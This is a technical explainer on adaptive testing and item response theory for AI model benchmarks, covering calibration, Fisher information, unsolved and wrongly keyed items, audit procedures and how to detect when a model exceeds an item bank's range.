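# Adaptive testing of AI models stronger than every model used to calibrate the items

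## How an adaptive test scores a model

In a computerized adaptive test, a program picks each question based on the answers so far. It gives a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, and it reports the result as a position on an ability scale rather than a percentage correct. Schools, licensing boards and armed forces have used such tests on people for decades. For AI models, the main attraction is saving money. A benchmark can hold thousands of questions, and many will be so easy or so hard for any one model that running them is nearly a waste.

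Two recent systems apply the method to language models: Fluid Benchmarking (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*) and ATLAS (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*). Both rely on estimates of each question's difficulty, made beforehand from existing models' answers. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language-model evaluation, warns that some adaptive methods need well-calibrated historical data to produce reliable scores. Relying on historical data is most problematic when a new model is stronger than every model in it.

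### Items, ability and the response curve

An item is one scored question or task, such as a multiple-choice question, a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, or a programming task with tests. An item bank is the set of items, with their estimated parameters, that the testing program draws from. Item response theory (IRT), the family of statistical models behind most adaptive tests, places test-takers and items on a single scale, where an AI model's position is its ability, θ, and an item's position is its difficulty, b. The further θ is above b, the more likely the model is to solve the item.

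The usual formula is the two-parameter logistic model:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The chance that a model succeeds on an item depends only on the gap between the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty b, and on the item's discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance rises near b. When θ equals b, the chance is one half. With a = 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, 88% at two units, and 98% at four. Each further unit multiplies the odds of success by $e^a$.

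Birnbaum's *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968), a standard early account, offers the logistic curve as a convenient substitute for the cumulative normal curve; after a rescaling by 1.7 the two never differ by as much as 0.01. (Some authors keep the 1.7 inside the formula. It is worth checking for, because it changes what "a = 1" means. Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS both leave it out.)

A third parameter covers guessing. Even a hopeless test-taker gets some multiple-choice questions right, so the curve should level off at some floor c instead of at zero:

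$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

With four options and blind guessing, c would be about 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty would succeed 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. Whether the extra parameter is worth fitting depends on the item bank. Li and colleagues compared versions with and without the guessing parameter on five benchmarks and found that it clearly helped on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On the other benchmarks, the two-parameter version sometimes estimated ability slightly more accurately but often needed much longer tests. For a strong model, the guessing parameter hardly changes the predicted chance of success, since both curves approach 1, but a correct answer counts for a little less when it might have been luck.

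Scoring a model whose item parameters are already in hand means asking which θ fits its answers best. The program multiplies together the probabilities of all the observed answers (this assumes that, at a given ability, success on one item does not affect the chance of success on another) and treats the product, the likelihood, as a function of θ. For the two-parameter model the likelihood peaks where

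$$\sum_j a_j\,(u_j - P_j(\theta)) = 0,$$

with $u_j$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In words, the estimate is the ability at which the expected score, with each item weighted by its discrimination, equals the score actually observed.

Briggs's *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* illustrates the effect of the weighting with two people who take the same two items and each get one right. The first item has discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0, and the second has a = 2 and b = 2. The person who solved only the first item gets an ability estimate of θ = 1.05, and the same arithmetic gives about 2.1 for the person who solved only the second. The second person scores higher because the second item has higher discrimination, not because it is harder. When people take the same items, the two-parameter model weights each correct answer only by the item's discrimination.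 Birnbaum showed that the sum of the discriminations of the solved items contains all the information the answers give about ability. Difficulty still affects scores in an adaptive test because different models face different items.

### Calibration and the choice of zero

Calibration means estimating a and b (and c, if there is one) from the answers of a group of test-takers. For AI models, the data form a table with one row for each calibration model, one column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. Nobody knows the models' abilities or the items' difficulties in advance, so the fitting program estimates both at once by looking for the values that make the whole table most probable. If only the models that do well on other items solve an item, that item gets a high b, and a model that solves such items gets a high θ.

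Calibration can require heavy computation. Hofmann and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method, with prior distributions on all parameters. Li and colleagues, who had far more models and a guessing parameter to fit, split each bank into 6 to 50 blocks and calibrated each block separately. This put each block on its own scale. Because every model had answered every item, they could then link the blocks using the models as common reference points.

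Even a perfect fit leaves the scale partly undetermined. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the gaps θ − b unchanged, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. They also stay the same if every ability and difficulty is doubled and every discrimination is halved. The scale therefore needs a chosen zero and unit. A common convention gives the calibration group a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so θ = 2 means two standard deviations above the average calibration model. If the items are recalibrated with a stronger group, the same model giving the same answers gets a lower θ.

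Other conventions tie the scale to named things:

- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 whole benchmarks on one scale, and set the commonsense benchmark WinoGrande at difficulty 0 with slope 1.
- The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of that work, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.
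- Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierCS 2*, a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, put the model Kimi K2.7 at 0 and count ten points per logit. A logit is the step that multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7.

Named anchors make numbers easier to compare over time. They do not add any evidence about abilities that no calibration model has.

Birnbaum points out that a tester may choose any rising curve for one item, because that choice simply defines the ability scale. The curves of all the other items are then claims that data can refute. For AI models, the data are the calibration models' answers, so testers can check the curves only in the calibrated range, the stretch of the scale on which calibration models both solved and failed items. Above that range, the logistic curve keeps rising towards 1 because of its formula, and nobody has observed whether real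 items behave that way.

### The adaptive loop

Once the item bank is calibrated, the test program starts with a provisional estimate of the model's ability, θ. Li and colleagues start at θ = 0, the middle of the scale, and so does *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which applies the same procedure to a language-model agent in production use. The program then gives the model the unused item whose answer should narrow the estimate most, marks the answer and re-estimates θ from all the answers so far. It repeats these steps until a stopping rule ends the test.

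The likelihood alone gives a poor estimate of ability after one or two answers, and it has no peak if every answer so far is correct. Systems therefore usually combine it with a prior, the distribution of ability that the tester assumes before seeing any answers. The result is the posterior distribution, and the ability estimate is its peak or its mean.

In this example, the bank has plenty of items at every difficulty, all with a = 1, and the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first item has b = 0. The model solves it, and the ability estimate, which is the peak of the posterior, moves from 0 to 0.40. The next item has b = 0.40. The model solves that too, and the estimate rises to 0.74. The model fails the third item, at b = 0.74, and the estimate drops to 0.45. As answers accumulate, the estimate changes less, and the items cluster around the difficulty at which the model succeeds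 about half the time.

The percentage correct on an adaptive test means very little, because the program steers every model it can towards 50%. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* notes that the pass rate on the selected questions can be far from the pass rate on the full benchmark. A score of 100% is therefore unusual, since it means the program tried to select items the model might fail and found none.

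Stopping rules come in two main kinds. A fixed-length rule ends the test after a set number of items. A precision rule ends it when the standard error of the estimate falls below a target, normally with a minimum and maximum test length.

### Which item is most informative

The loop needs a measure of how much an answer is worth, and the standard one is Fisher information. For the two-parameter model it is

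$$I(\theta) = a^2\,P(\theta)\,\bigl(1-P(\theta)\bigr).$$

The product P(1 − P) is the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome, which measures how uncertain the result is before the model answers. It is largest, at one quarter, when P is one half, which happens when ability equals difficulty. Information therefore peaks at θ = b, with the value a²/4. (A guessing parameter lowers the peak and shifts it slightly above b.) As P approaches 1, the factor 1 − P goes to zero, and so does the information. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), another study of adaptive testing for language models, describes this case in terms of nearly certain outcomes, and observing such an outcome adds almost no information.

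| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success, a = 1 | Information, a = 1 | Information, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.001 |

The last two columns show that an item with a = 2 gives four times as much information as an ordinary item when its difficulty matches the model's ability, but less than an ordinary item when it is two units too easy, and almost none at four units. When ability is far above an item's difficulty, the information is roughly $a^2e^{-a(\theta-b)}$, so each further unit of ability divides it by $e^a$. The items that make an adaptive test efficient inside the calibrated range are therefore the first to stop being useful for models above it.

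Information adds up over items. The standard error of the estimate is approximately

$$SE(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\hat\theta)}},$$

which is why picking the most informative item amounts to picking the one with the largest expected drop in variance, as *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) states. A standard error of 0.1 takes 100 units of information, or 400 items with a = 1, every one of them exactly at the model's level. ATLAS reaches that target on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday sentence completions, with 41 items on average. That works out at some 2.4 units per item and so implies discriminations above 3. Such steep items lose about 95% of their remaining information with each unit that a model climbs beyond them.

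### Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS

Both systems took their calibration data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for openly available models, and fitted a separate scale for each benchmark. Otherwise their designs differ at almost every step.

| | Fluid Benchmarking | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration models | 102 | 3,467 to 4,680, depending on the benchmark |
| Response curve | two-parameter | three-parameter |
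| Next item | the most informative | a random pick from the five most informative |
| Ability estimate | peak of the posterior | mean of the posterior |
| Stopping rule | fixed length, 10 to 500 items in the experiments | standard error of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, within 30 to 500 items |

Fluid Benchmarking is designed to track a model through pretraining, when developers want a score at every checkpoint and the model's ability changes enormously between the first and the last. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on six models, with 61 to 94 checkpoints each. To check whether the scores applied beyond a single benchmark, they used a model's score on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same capability. With 10 items, the predictions were off by an average of 10.1 ranks, compared with 20.0 for plain accuracy on 10 random items. With 500 items, the advantage nearly disappeared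 (8.3 compared with 9.1).

Ability estimates also kept rising late in training, after accuracy had flattened. On HellaSwag, for example, scores from random sampling showed no consistent improvement over the last 30% of one model's training run, while the adaptive score kept climbing. Adaptive testing therefore delays saturation, the state in which the strongest models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. It does this by making better use of the hard items already in the bank, so it helps only while there are hard items that the model sometimes fails. The test also doesn't need a fixed length. In one demonstration, each test stopped based on its standard error instead, and the number of items needed ranged from about 20 early in training to over 80 midway.

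The 102 calibration models are all pretrained. The researchers left out fine-tuned, merged and distilled models because clusters of near-copies could skew the fit. The ATLAS pool is about forty times larger, but it contains fewer independent models than its size suggests. In its data for ARC, a set of science questions, 321 models belong to the Mixtral family.

ATLAS is for finished models, and its headline results are about economy. On HellaSwag it needed 41 items out of 5,600 to land, on average, within 0.157 of the ability that the full bank gives. Those results come from test models that Li and colleagues set aside by stratified random sampling, a tenth of the pool, so that the test group would have much the same spread of ability as the calibration group. That is a sensible way to measure efficiency, and it means that the main figures describe models inside the calibrated range. (The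 group also ran separate checks on a held-out model family and on later releases.)

Whether the item bank keeps items that no model solved also matters at the top of the scale. ATLAS removes them, because it discards all items on which the models' answers hardly vary. Fluid Benchmarking's bank can contain them, all with effectively the same difficulty, the highest in the bank.

### When the model is above every calibration model

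A new model may well be stronger than all the calibration models. Of the models in the ATLAS data for ARC whose release dates are known, nine in ten came out before May 2024, and a leading model of late 2026 would be much stronger than nearly all of them. Newer item banks may have more items that are hard enough for strong models. In Mang and colleagues' set of 48 research tasks, the median task's difficulty is about level with the strongest agent's ability, and every agent failed the same 16 tasks, though these results cover only twelve agents at one point in time.

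The test starts normally. The model solves items of middling difficulty, its estimated ability rises, and within a few steps the program is choosing the hardest items in the bank. The model solves those too. The program has no harder items left, so it chooses the most informative of those that remain, which are increasingly easy. Each new success adds almost no information because it was nearly certain beforehand.

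A fixed-length test ends after a set number of items and reports an estimate that looks like any other. If the test instead stops once the standard error is small enough, the outcome depends on the estimator. If the estimate rises well above the items' difficulties, the standard error stays large and the test runs to its maximum length. If a prior keeps the estimate within the range of those difficulties, the standard error is calculated there, where the items appear informative, and the test may end early with an apparently precise result.

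Hofmann and colleagues write that their ability estimates are not capped at the level of the strongest calibration model, but that a fixed calibration cannot distinguish finer levels of difficulty among items that no calibration model solved. They recommend regularly updating the calibration with new results. The same problem occurs with whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' index separates two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3, but they note that both would probably ace WinoGrande.

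A small example makes the problem concrete. Take a scale on which the calibration models have mean ability 0 and standard deviation 1, and twenty items, each with a = 1 and b = 2. If the calibration group is roughly normal, only about one calibration model in forty has an ability above 2. A new model answers all twenty items correctly. The easier items that a real test would have used on the way up make little difference, since a model at θ = 4 solves an item with b = 0 about 98% of the time, so the example leaves them out. The likelihood of this all-correct record is

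$$L(\theta) = \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-2)}}\right)^{20}.$$

A model at θ = 2 has about a one-in-a-million chance of answering all twenty items correctly, so a perfect record nearly rules out an ability as low as the items' difficulty. The probability is 8% at θ = 4, 70% at θ = 6 and 95% at θ = 8. Moving from 4 to 6 therefore multiplies the likelihood by almost nine, but moving from 6 to 8 multiplies it by less than 1.4, and above 8 it keeps rising only slightly. Fisher information also falls over this range. The twenty items together provide 5 units at θ = 2, which gives a standard error of 0.45, but only 0.35 units at θ = 6, where the standard error would be 1.7.

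## What calibration does to the hardest items

The twenty-item example took every item's difficulty as given. In a real bank, the difficulty estimates are least reliable for the hardest items, and many of those items may be broken. Both problems exist before a stronger model is tested.

### Items that no calibration model solved

Suppose that all N calibration models fail an item. Calibration looks for the difficulty b that makes this column of zeros most probable. The likelihood is

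$$L(b)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+e^{a(\theta_i-b)}}.$$

When every calibration model fails an item, raising its difficulty parameter b makes each failure more probable, so the likelihood climbs towards 1 and never peaks. The same thing happens when estimating the ability of a model that answers every item correctly. The item may be too hard for these models, or something may be wrong with it, but the data don't show how hard it is. They also don't show its discrimination, because its success rate was zero for every model.

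When only a few calibration models solve an item, the estimate of its difficulty b is finite but imprecise. If k models solved it, the standard error of b is at least about $1/(a\sqrt{k})$, even when the models' abilities and the item's discrimination a are known exactly. This is because the expected number of solvers, the sum of P over the models, equals k at the best-fitting b, so the information, the sum of a²P(1 − P), must be smaller than a²k. With a = 1, the standard error is at least 1 with one solver, and reducing it to 0.2 takes at least 25 solvers.

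### Deleting, tying or predicting failure

ATLAS deletes unsolved items. Li and colleagues discard an item if the standard deviation of its 0-or-1 scores is below 1%, if more than 95% of models solve it, or if its correlation with the models' total scores is below 0.1. The correlation is

$$r=\frac{\bar T_1-\bar T_0}{s_T}\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where p is the share of models that solved the item, $\bar T_1$ and $\bar T_0$ are the mean total scores of the models that solved it and of those that failed it, and $s_T$ is the standard deviation of total scores. The table applies the filters to hard items in a pool of 3,747 models, the number behind the ARC calibration.

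| Models that solved the item | Standard deviation of its scores | Lead in total score that the solvers need, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | deleted in any case |
| 1 | 1.6% | 6.1 |
| 5 | 3.7% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 5.2% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 7.3% | 1.4 |

Among the hardest items, the first filter removes only those that no model solved, while the correlation filter removes many more. If total scores were normally distributed, the best of 3,747 models would score about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the correlation filter would remove an item with one solver even if that solver were the best model in the pool. It would keep an item with five solvers only if they came from roughly the top 1%. In a pool of 102 models, a lone solver would need to score only 1.0 standard deviations above the mean for the item to be kept. Whether the filter keeps a hard item therefore depends a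 lot on how many weaker models are in the pool.

Deleting items that no model in the pool solved is reasonable if the aim is to compare those models, because such items don't help distinguish them and destabilise the fit. But it also makes the test less useful for measuring later models that could solve some of the deleted items.

Fluid Benchmarking's model gives the same maximum difficulty to every item that no calibration model solved, because the response data for these items are identical. That value comes from the prior on difficulty, since the likelihood alone would make it infinite. For example, suppose there are 102 calibration models with standard normal abilities, an unsolved item with discrimination a = 1, and a normal prior on difficulty centred at 0. The item's most probable difficulty is 3.7 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 4.9 if it is 2. Fluid Benchmarking uses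 hierarchical priors, so the spread of the other items' difficulties also affects the value. A new model that solves half of the tied items gets an ability estimate near their shared difficulty, so its estimate also depends on the prior.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* leaves items that no calibration model solved out of the fit and predicts the majority outcome for them, so it predicts that every new model will fail them. Its dataset, WILD, holds the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items. Each test of the method fits on 55 randomly chosen models and predicts the other ten, so the new models are about as strong as the old ones and the rule should do well. If none of 55 models solved an item, the solve rate among similar models is below 5.3% with 95% confidence. That bound does not apply to a much stronger model. The prediction would be wrong for each of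 these items the stronger model solved, and solving them would not raise its ability estimate, because the items have no parameters.

### Hard, wrongly keyed, ambiguous or impossible

The answer key is the reference answer, or the set of program tests, that decides whether a response counts as correct. An item can defeat every calibration model because it is hard, but also because its key or its wording is bad. Two audits, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), supply examples of bad items:

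- A wrongly keyed item asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels before it hits the ground. The source textbook gives 209.1 metres. When the makers of a later benchmark turned the problem into a ten-option question, the key became 198.7, and another benchmark copied the error.
- An ambiguous item prices a carriage ride at $15 for the first paid hour, with each later hour "twice the cost". The key reads this as $30 for every later hour. Most models double the price each hour instead, and they get no credit.
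- An impossible item asks for a software fix and then tests it by importing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions.

Bad items are common among those that strong models fail. OpenAI audited the 138 of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests rejected working solutions over implementation details, in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other problems. An earlier review, with three experts per problem, had already cut the set from 1,699 problems to 500. The flawed tasks, about 82 in all, would be 16% of the full benchmark even if every unaudited task were sound.

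The successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, was not much better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. In mathematics, a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), came out in June. Across all tiers, it fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, seven of them from the research-level tier.

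Among 20,986 items, Land and Bikel found 27 unsolved ones, on which every general-purpose model in their panel disagreed with the key. They read all 27 and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be a matter of taste, leaving none that was simply hard. Most of these items ask which of two responses is better, so the result does not carry over to a bank of research mathematics, but it is a reason not to assume that an unsolved item is very difficult.

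### Finding bad items from the answers

Reading every item takes a lot of work, so auditors use statistics to find items that may be flawed. If one ability drives all the answers, models that solve a given item should also tend to do better on the rest. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore flags items whose correlations with other items, or with the total score, are low or negative. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged items. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, no single statistic found all 88 invalid questions among 997. The paper also reports that incorrect answer keys can distort rankings near a benchmark's ceiling. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the corrections and second from the top afterwards.

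Correlations are of little use for the hardest items. They are undefined for an item that no model solved, and when only one or two models solved it, they mostly reflect which models happened to succeed.

Land and Bikel use a more elaborate response curve, the four-parameter model:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c+\frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The new parameter d is the upper asymptote, or ceiling, which is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model's answer matches the key. In the two- and three-parameter models, d is 1. Psychometricians added d to allow for careless slips by able people. For a benchmark item, a low d can mean that the key is wrong.

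They first estimate the abilities of 114 models, using only items on which stronger models tend to do better. They then hold the abilities fixed and fit each item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. With a ceiling of 0, the curve falls as ability rises. The forced-ceiling indicator is the difference in average log-likelihood between the two fits, and a positive value means that the answers look more like strong models moving away from the key than towards it. (Fitting d freely works less well, partly because most estimates pile up at almost exactly 1, leaving little to rank by.)

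The indicator was positive for 874 items. GPT-5.4, which weighed the arguments of models on both sides, classified 81% of them as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the other items. Among the 200 highest-ranked items, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled.

For the audit, Land and Bikel keep item difficulty, b, between −2 and 2. Removing the lower bound made no difference, but removing the upper one lowered precision in the top 200 by about five percentage points. This is probably because, without an upper bound, the fit can account for strong models' failures by placing an item's difficulty above every model's ability, so an item with a wrong key looks extremely hard. The same bound would be a mistake in scoring, because it would hold a sound item of difficulty 4 at 2. A tester therefore needs one fit for the audit and another for the ability scale.

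The method can also flag correctly keyed items. It flagged six of the 165 items from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that Land and Bikel assumed to be correctly keyed. On these six, weak models guessed almost at random while strong models agreed on a plausible wrong option. The models' answers alone cannot distinguish that pattern from a wrong key. Precision among the top 100 items also fell with smaller panels, from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. Items that every model failed are not included in the fit, so someone has to read them.

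### Whether adaptive selection avoids bad items

Adaptive testing itself gives some protection against mislabelled items. These items tend to have low discrimination, because success on them has little to do with ability, so the program rarely picks them. Hofmann and colleagues used another group's annotations of errors in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to count the mislabelled items in 100-item sessions. Random selection drew an average of 0.75 per session, and Fluid Benchmarking drew 0.01.

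That count comes from checkpoints of models in pretraining, for which the bank presumably had plenty of steep items at the right level. It probably does not hold for a model whose ability is above the whole bank, because steep items lose information fastest once they are too easy. Three units below the model's ability, an item with a = 2 gives 0.010 units of information and one with a = 0.5 gives 0.037. If the ability estimate climbs that far, the selection rule starts to favour the less steep items it used to avoid.

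No calibration model solved the items tied at the top, so their discriminations, like their difficulties, come from the prior. A wrongly keyed item therefore gets the same estimates as a sound one. The program is equally likely to pick either, and a strong model soon reaches these items.

### How one wrong key changes the score

Return to the twenty items with a = 1 and b = 2, and let a very strong model answer all of them properly. If one key is wrong, the grader records 19 successes and a failure. The likelihood now peaks where the expected score is 19 out of 20:

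$$\hat\theta = 2+\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}=4.94,\qquad SE=\frac{1}{\sqrt{20\times0.95\times0.05}}=1.03.$$

With correct keys, the likelihood would have had no peak, and the result would have shown only that the model's ability was somewhere above the bank. The wrong key produces an estimate of 4.94, give or take one, which looks like an ordinary measurement. Every model strong enough to answer all twenty items properly gets the same estimate, because it depends only on the bank.

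More items make this worse, because the estimate stays at 4.94 while its standard error shrinks, to 0.46 with 100 items and five wrong keys and to 0.23 with 400 items and twenty wrong keys. Steeper items lower the false ceiling. With a = 2, the original twenty items give an estimate of 3.47. A tester who relies on perfect records to tell when a model has outgrown the bank would also miss this one.

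A model may get credit on a broken item because it has seen the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning drew on release notes for the software. Land and Bikel found a reward model (a model trained to score other models' responses) that agreed with 78% of the answer keys their method flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. If a model answers every item correctly, including items that no one could solve from the question alone, the first thing to suspect is contamination, meaning that the model saw the answers in training.

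### Allowing for a ceiling below 1

Testers can also use the four-parameter model for scoring. If every item in the example has d = 0.95, an AI model of unlimited ability would be expected to get 19 out of 20, so the likelihood again rises without a peak, as it should. With d = 0.98, the estimate is finite but rises from 4.94 to 5.46. If an audit has identified the bad item, the tester can delete it, leaving 19 successes out of 19.

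A lower ceiling reduces the information an item gives, because a strong model's failure might come from a flaw in the item. With a ceiling of d = 0.95 and no guessing, an item three units below the model's ability gives about half the information it would give with d = 1. At four units below, it gives about a quarter.

The larger problem is estimating d, an item's ceiling, for the hardest items, where the estimate matters most. Estimating it requires responses from models well above the item's difficulty, and the calibration group has none. The table compares two curves that responses from such a group could hardly distinguish.

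| Ability | Chance of success on a sound, very hard item (a = 1, b = 4, d = 1) | Chance of success on an easier item with a bad key (a = 1.3, b = 1.7, d = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 6 | 88% | 20% |

If no calibration model has an ability above 2, the curves are easiest to tell apart near an ability of 1, and doing so would take about two thousand models at that level. A single model at 6 would give a strong indication immediately, but the item bank is supposed to be ready before such a model is available. A cautious compromise is to give all the hardest items the same ceiling, set from the error rate that a human audit finds in a sample of them, and to report how much the score changes when that ceiling changes.

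### Auditing the top items before use

You can't tell a hard item from a bad one by the answers, so someone has to inspect the items. The steps below, listed in order, draw on the audits above.

1. List every item with no solver or only a handful, including those that a filter deleted. Add the items that the forced-ceiling indicator flags and those that several of the strongest calibration models fail.
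2. Read the strongest models' wrong answers. If models from different developers agree on the same wrong answer, check the key first. Agreement only moves an item up the queue, as the GPQA cases show.
3. Ask at least two experts to solve each item without seeing the key, and then to compare their answers with it. For programming tasks, they should also check that the description mentions everything the tests demand, and write a second working solution to see if it passes.
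4. Expect the reviewers to disagree, and have another person settle those cases. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, according to The Decoder, an automated screen flagged 286 tasks, AI agents examined them, and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 as flawed. Five developers who reviewed the same cases in parallel flagged 249. The two reviews agreed in 74% of cases.
5. Correct wrong keys and regrade the calibration models' stored answers. An item that looked unsolvable may turn out to be easy. Treat a reworded item as new, because the old answers no longer apply to it.
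6. Keep the items that experts confirm as sound but that no model has solved, and mark their difficulty as unknown. They are the most valuable items in the bank for a stronger model.
7. When a strong new model takes the test, review each of its failures before reporting a score. There should be few of them, so this is cheap. Review a sample of its successes on hard items as well, because removing only the bad items that the model failed would push its score up.

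## Detecting that a model is above the bank's range

An audit can confirm that the hardest items are sound, but not that they are hard enough for the next model. Whoever runs the test has to notice when a model is above the bank's range, and most of the evidence for that is in the item-by-item log rather than the final score.

### The signs in the order they appear

The earliest sign is a long run of correct answers. If each item matches the model's ability, the model has about a 50% chance of solving it, so ten correct answers in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries. A run at the start means less, because the program begins in the middle of the scale and any strong model solves its first several items. A run is stronger evidence if it continues after the program has reached the hardest items.

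From that point, the ability estimate keeps rising while the difficulty of the chosen items stays level or falls, so the predicted chance of success on the next item rises further above one half. The table continues the earlier example, in which every item has a = 1 and b = 2 and the model answers every item correctly. The prior is standard normal, and the ability estimate is the peak of the posterior. The last column gives the standard error for a model whose ability equals the difficulty of every item it takes.

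| Correct answers, no failures | Estimate | Predicted success on the next item | Standard error | Standard error with matched items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.90 | 71% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 3.54 | 82% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 4.16 | 90% | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 95% | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 6.35 | 99% | 0.40 | 0.09 |

After 20 answers there is little sign of a problem. The next item still provides 58% of its peak information, because the prior keeps the estimate fairly close to the items' difficulties. This falls to 19% after 100 answers and 5% after 500, by which point more answers barely reduce the standard error. Doubling the length of a test with matched items cuts the standard error by 29%, but here going from 20 answers to 40 cuts it by only 12%.

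The estimate may also be limited by the computing grid, the finite set of ability values the program uses in its calculations. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, notes that the usual grid covers four standard deviations either side of the mean. On that grid, a maximum-likelihood program would score the twenty-item record at exactly 4, with a standard error of 0.69, and widening the grid to 6 would move the score to 6. The problem is harder to notice with a posterior mean, because cutting off the part of the posterior above 4, about a fifth of it, lowers the mean only from 3.6 to 3.4.

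An estimate at a boundary can also spoil item selection. In one of Choi's simulated adaptive tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program used maximum-likelihood estimates and treated information as zero outside the range 0.02 to 0.98. Once an estimate reached the boundary, every item was assigned zero information, so the program chose items effectively at random. The typical error among the top fifth of test-takers was 0.148, compared with 0.051 when the program used the posterior mean.

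The last signs appear when the estimate is calculated again with a longer test or a different prior. In the table, the estimate climbs from 3.54 to 6.35 only because the test got longer. The estimate is also sensitive to the prior. Doubling the prior's standard deviation moves the twenty-item estimate from 3.54 to 4.76, about two standard errors. If the model had solved ten of the twenty items, the same change would have moved its estimate from 1.66 to 1.90, about half a standard error.

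A quick calculation can also check whether the reported ability fits the model's answers. A model with an ability of 3.54 should fail about 3.5 of the twenty items, and it would get all twenty right only 2% of the time. This model failed none, so its reported ability is probably too low. The check gets weaker as items get steeper. With a = 3, the estimated ability is 2.98, the expected number of failures is one, and the chance of getting all twenty right is 36%.

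A more direct approach is to compare the model's estimated ability with the abilities of the calibration models. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) do this in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. They assume that their nine reference models span the abilities of the models to be tested, and when a new model's estimate falls outside that span, they stop relying on the fixed bank and generate new items. This is sensible, but it depends on the estimate being roughly right. If the best calibration model had an ability of 3.5, a model that solved twenty items with a = 3 would get an estimate of 2.98 and be treated as within range, however strong it really was.

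### What a stopping rule does

For an all-correct record, it's possible to work out exactly when a precision rule would end the test. With n identical items and a standard normal prior, the posterior peaks where

$$\theta = a\,n\,(1-p),$$

where p is the predicted chance of success at that ability. The information there is $a^2np(1-p)$, which is just aθp. With a = 1 it is θp, so twenty correct answers give 3.54 × 0.82 = 2.9 units and a standard error of 0.59.

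A standard error of 0.3 takes 11.1 units, so the estimate itself has to climb to about 11.1. At that ability, a model would fail an item with b = 2 about once in 9,000 attempts, and pulling the estimate up that far against the prior takes roughly 100,000 correct answers. No test will run that long. Higher discrimination changes the picture completely:

| Discrimination a | Estimate after 20 correct answers | Standard error | Correct answers needed to reach 0.3 |
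|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.54 | 0.59 | about 100,000 |
| 2 | 3.22 | 0.41 | about 3,400 |
| 3 | 2.98 | 0.34 | about 220 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 0.30 | 24 |

When items are steep, the test stops early and gives an ability estimate that looks precise, even though the model has answered every item correctly. Steeper items also lower the estimate, because less ability is enough to make a perfect record likely.

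The result also holds for mixed items. For any all-correct record under the two-parameter model and this prior, the standard error at the peak is at least $1/\sqrt{a_{\max}\hat\theta}$, where $a_{\max}$ is the highest discrimination among the items given. An estimate of 4 with a standard error of 0.1 would need an item with a discrimination of at least 25.

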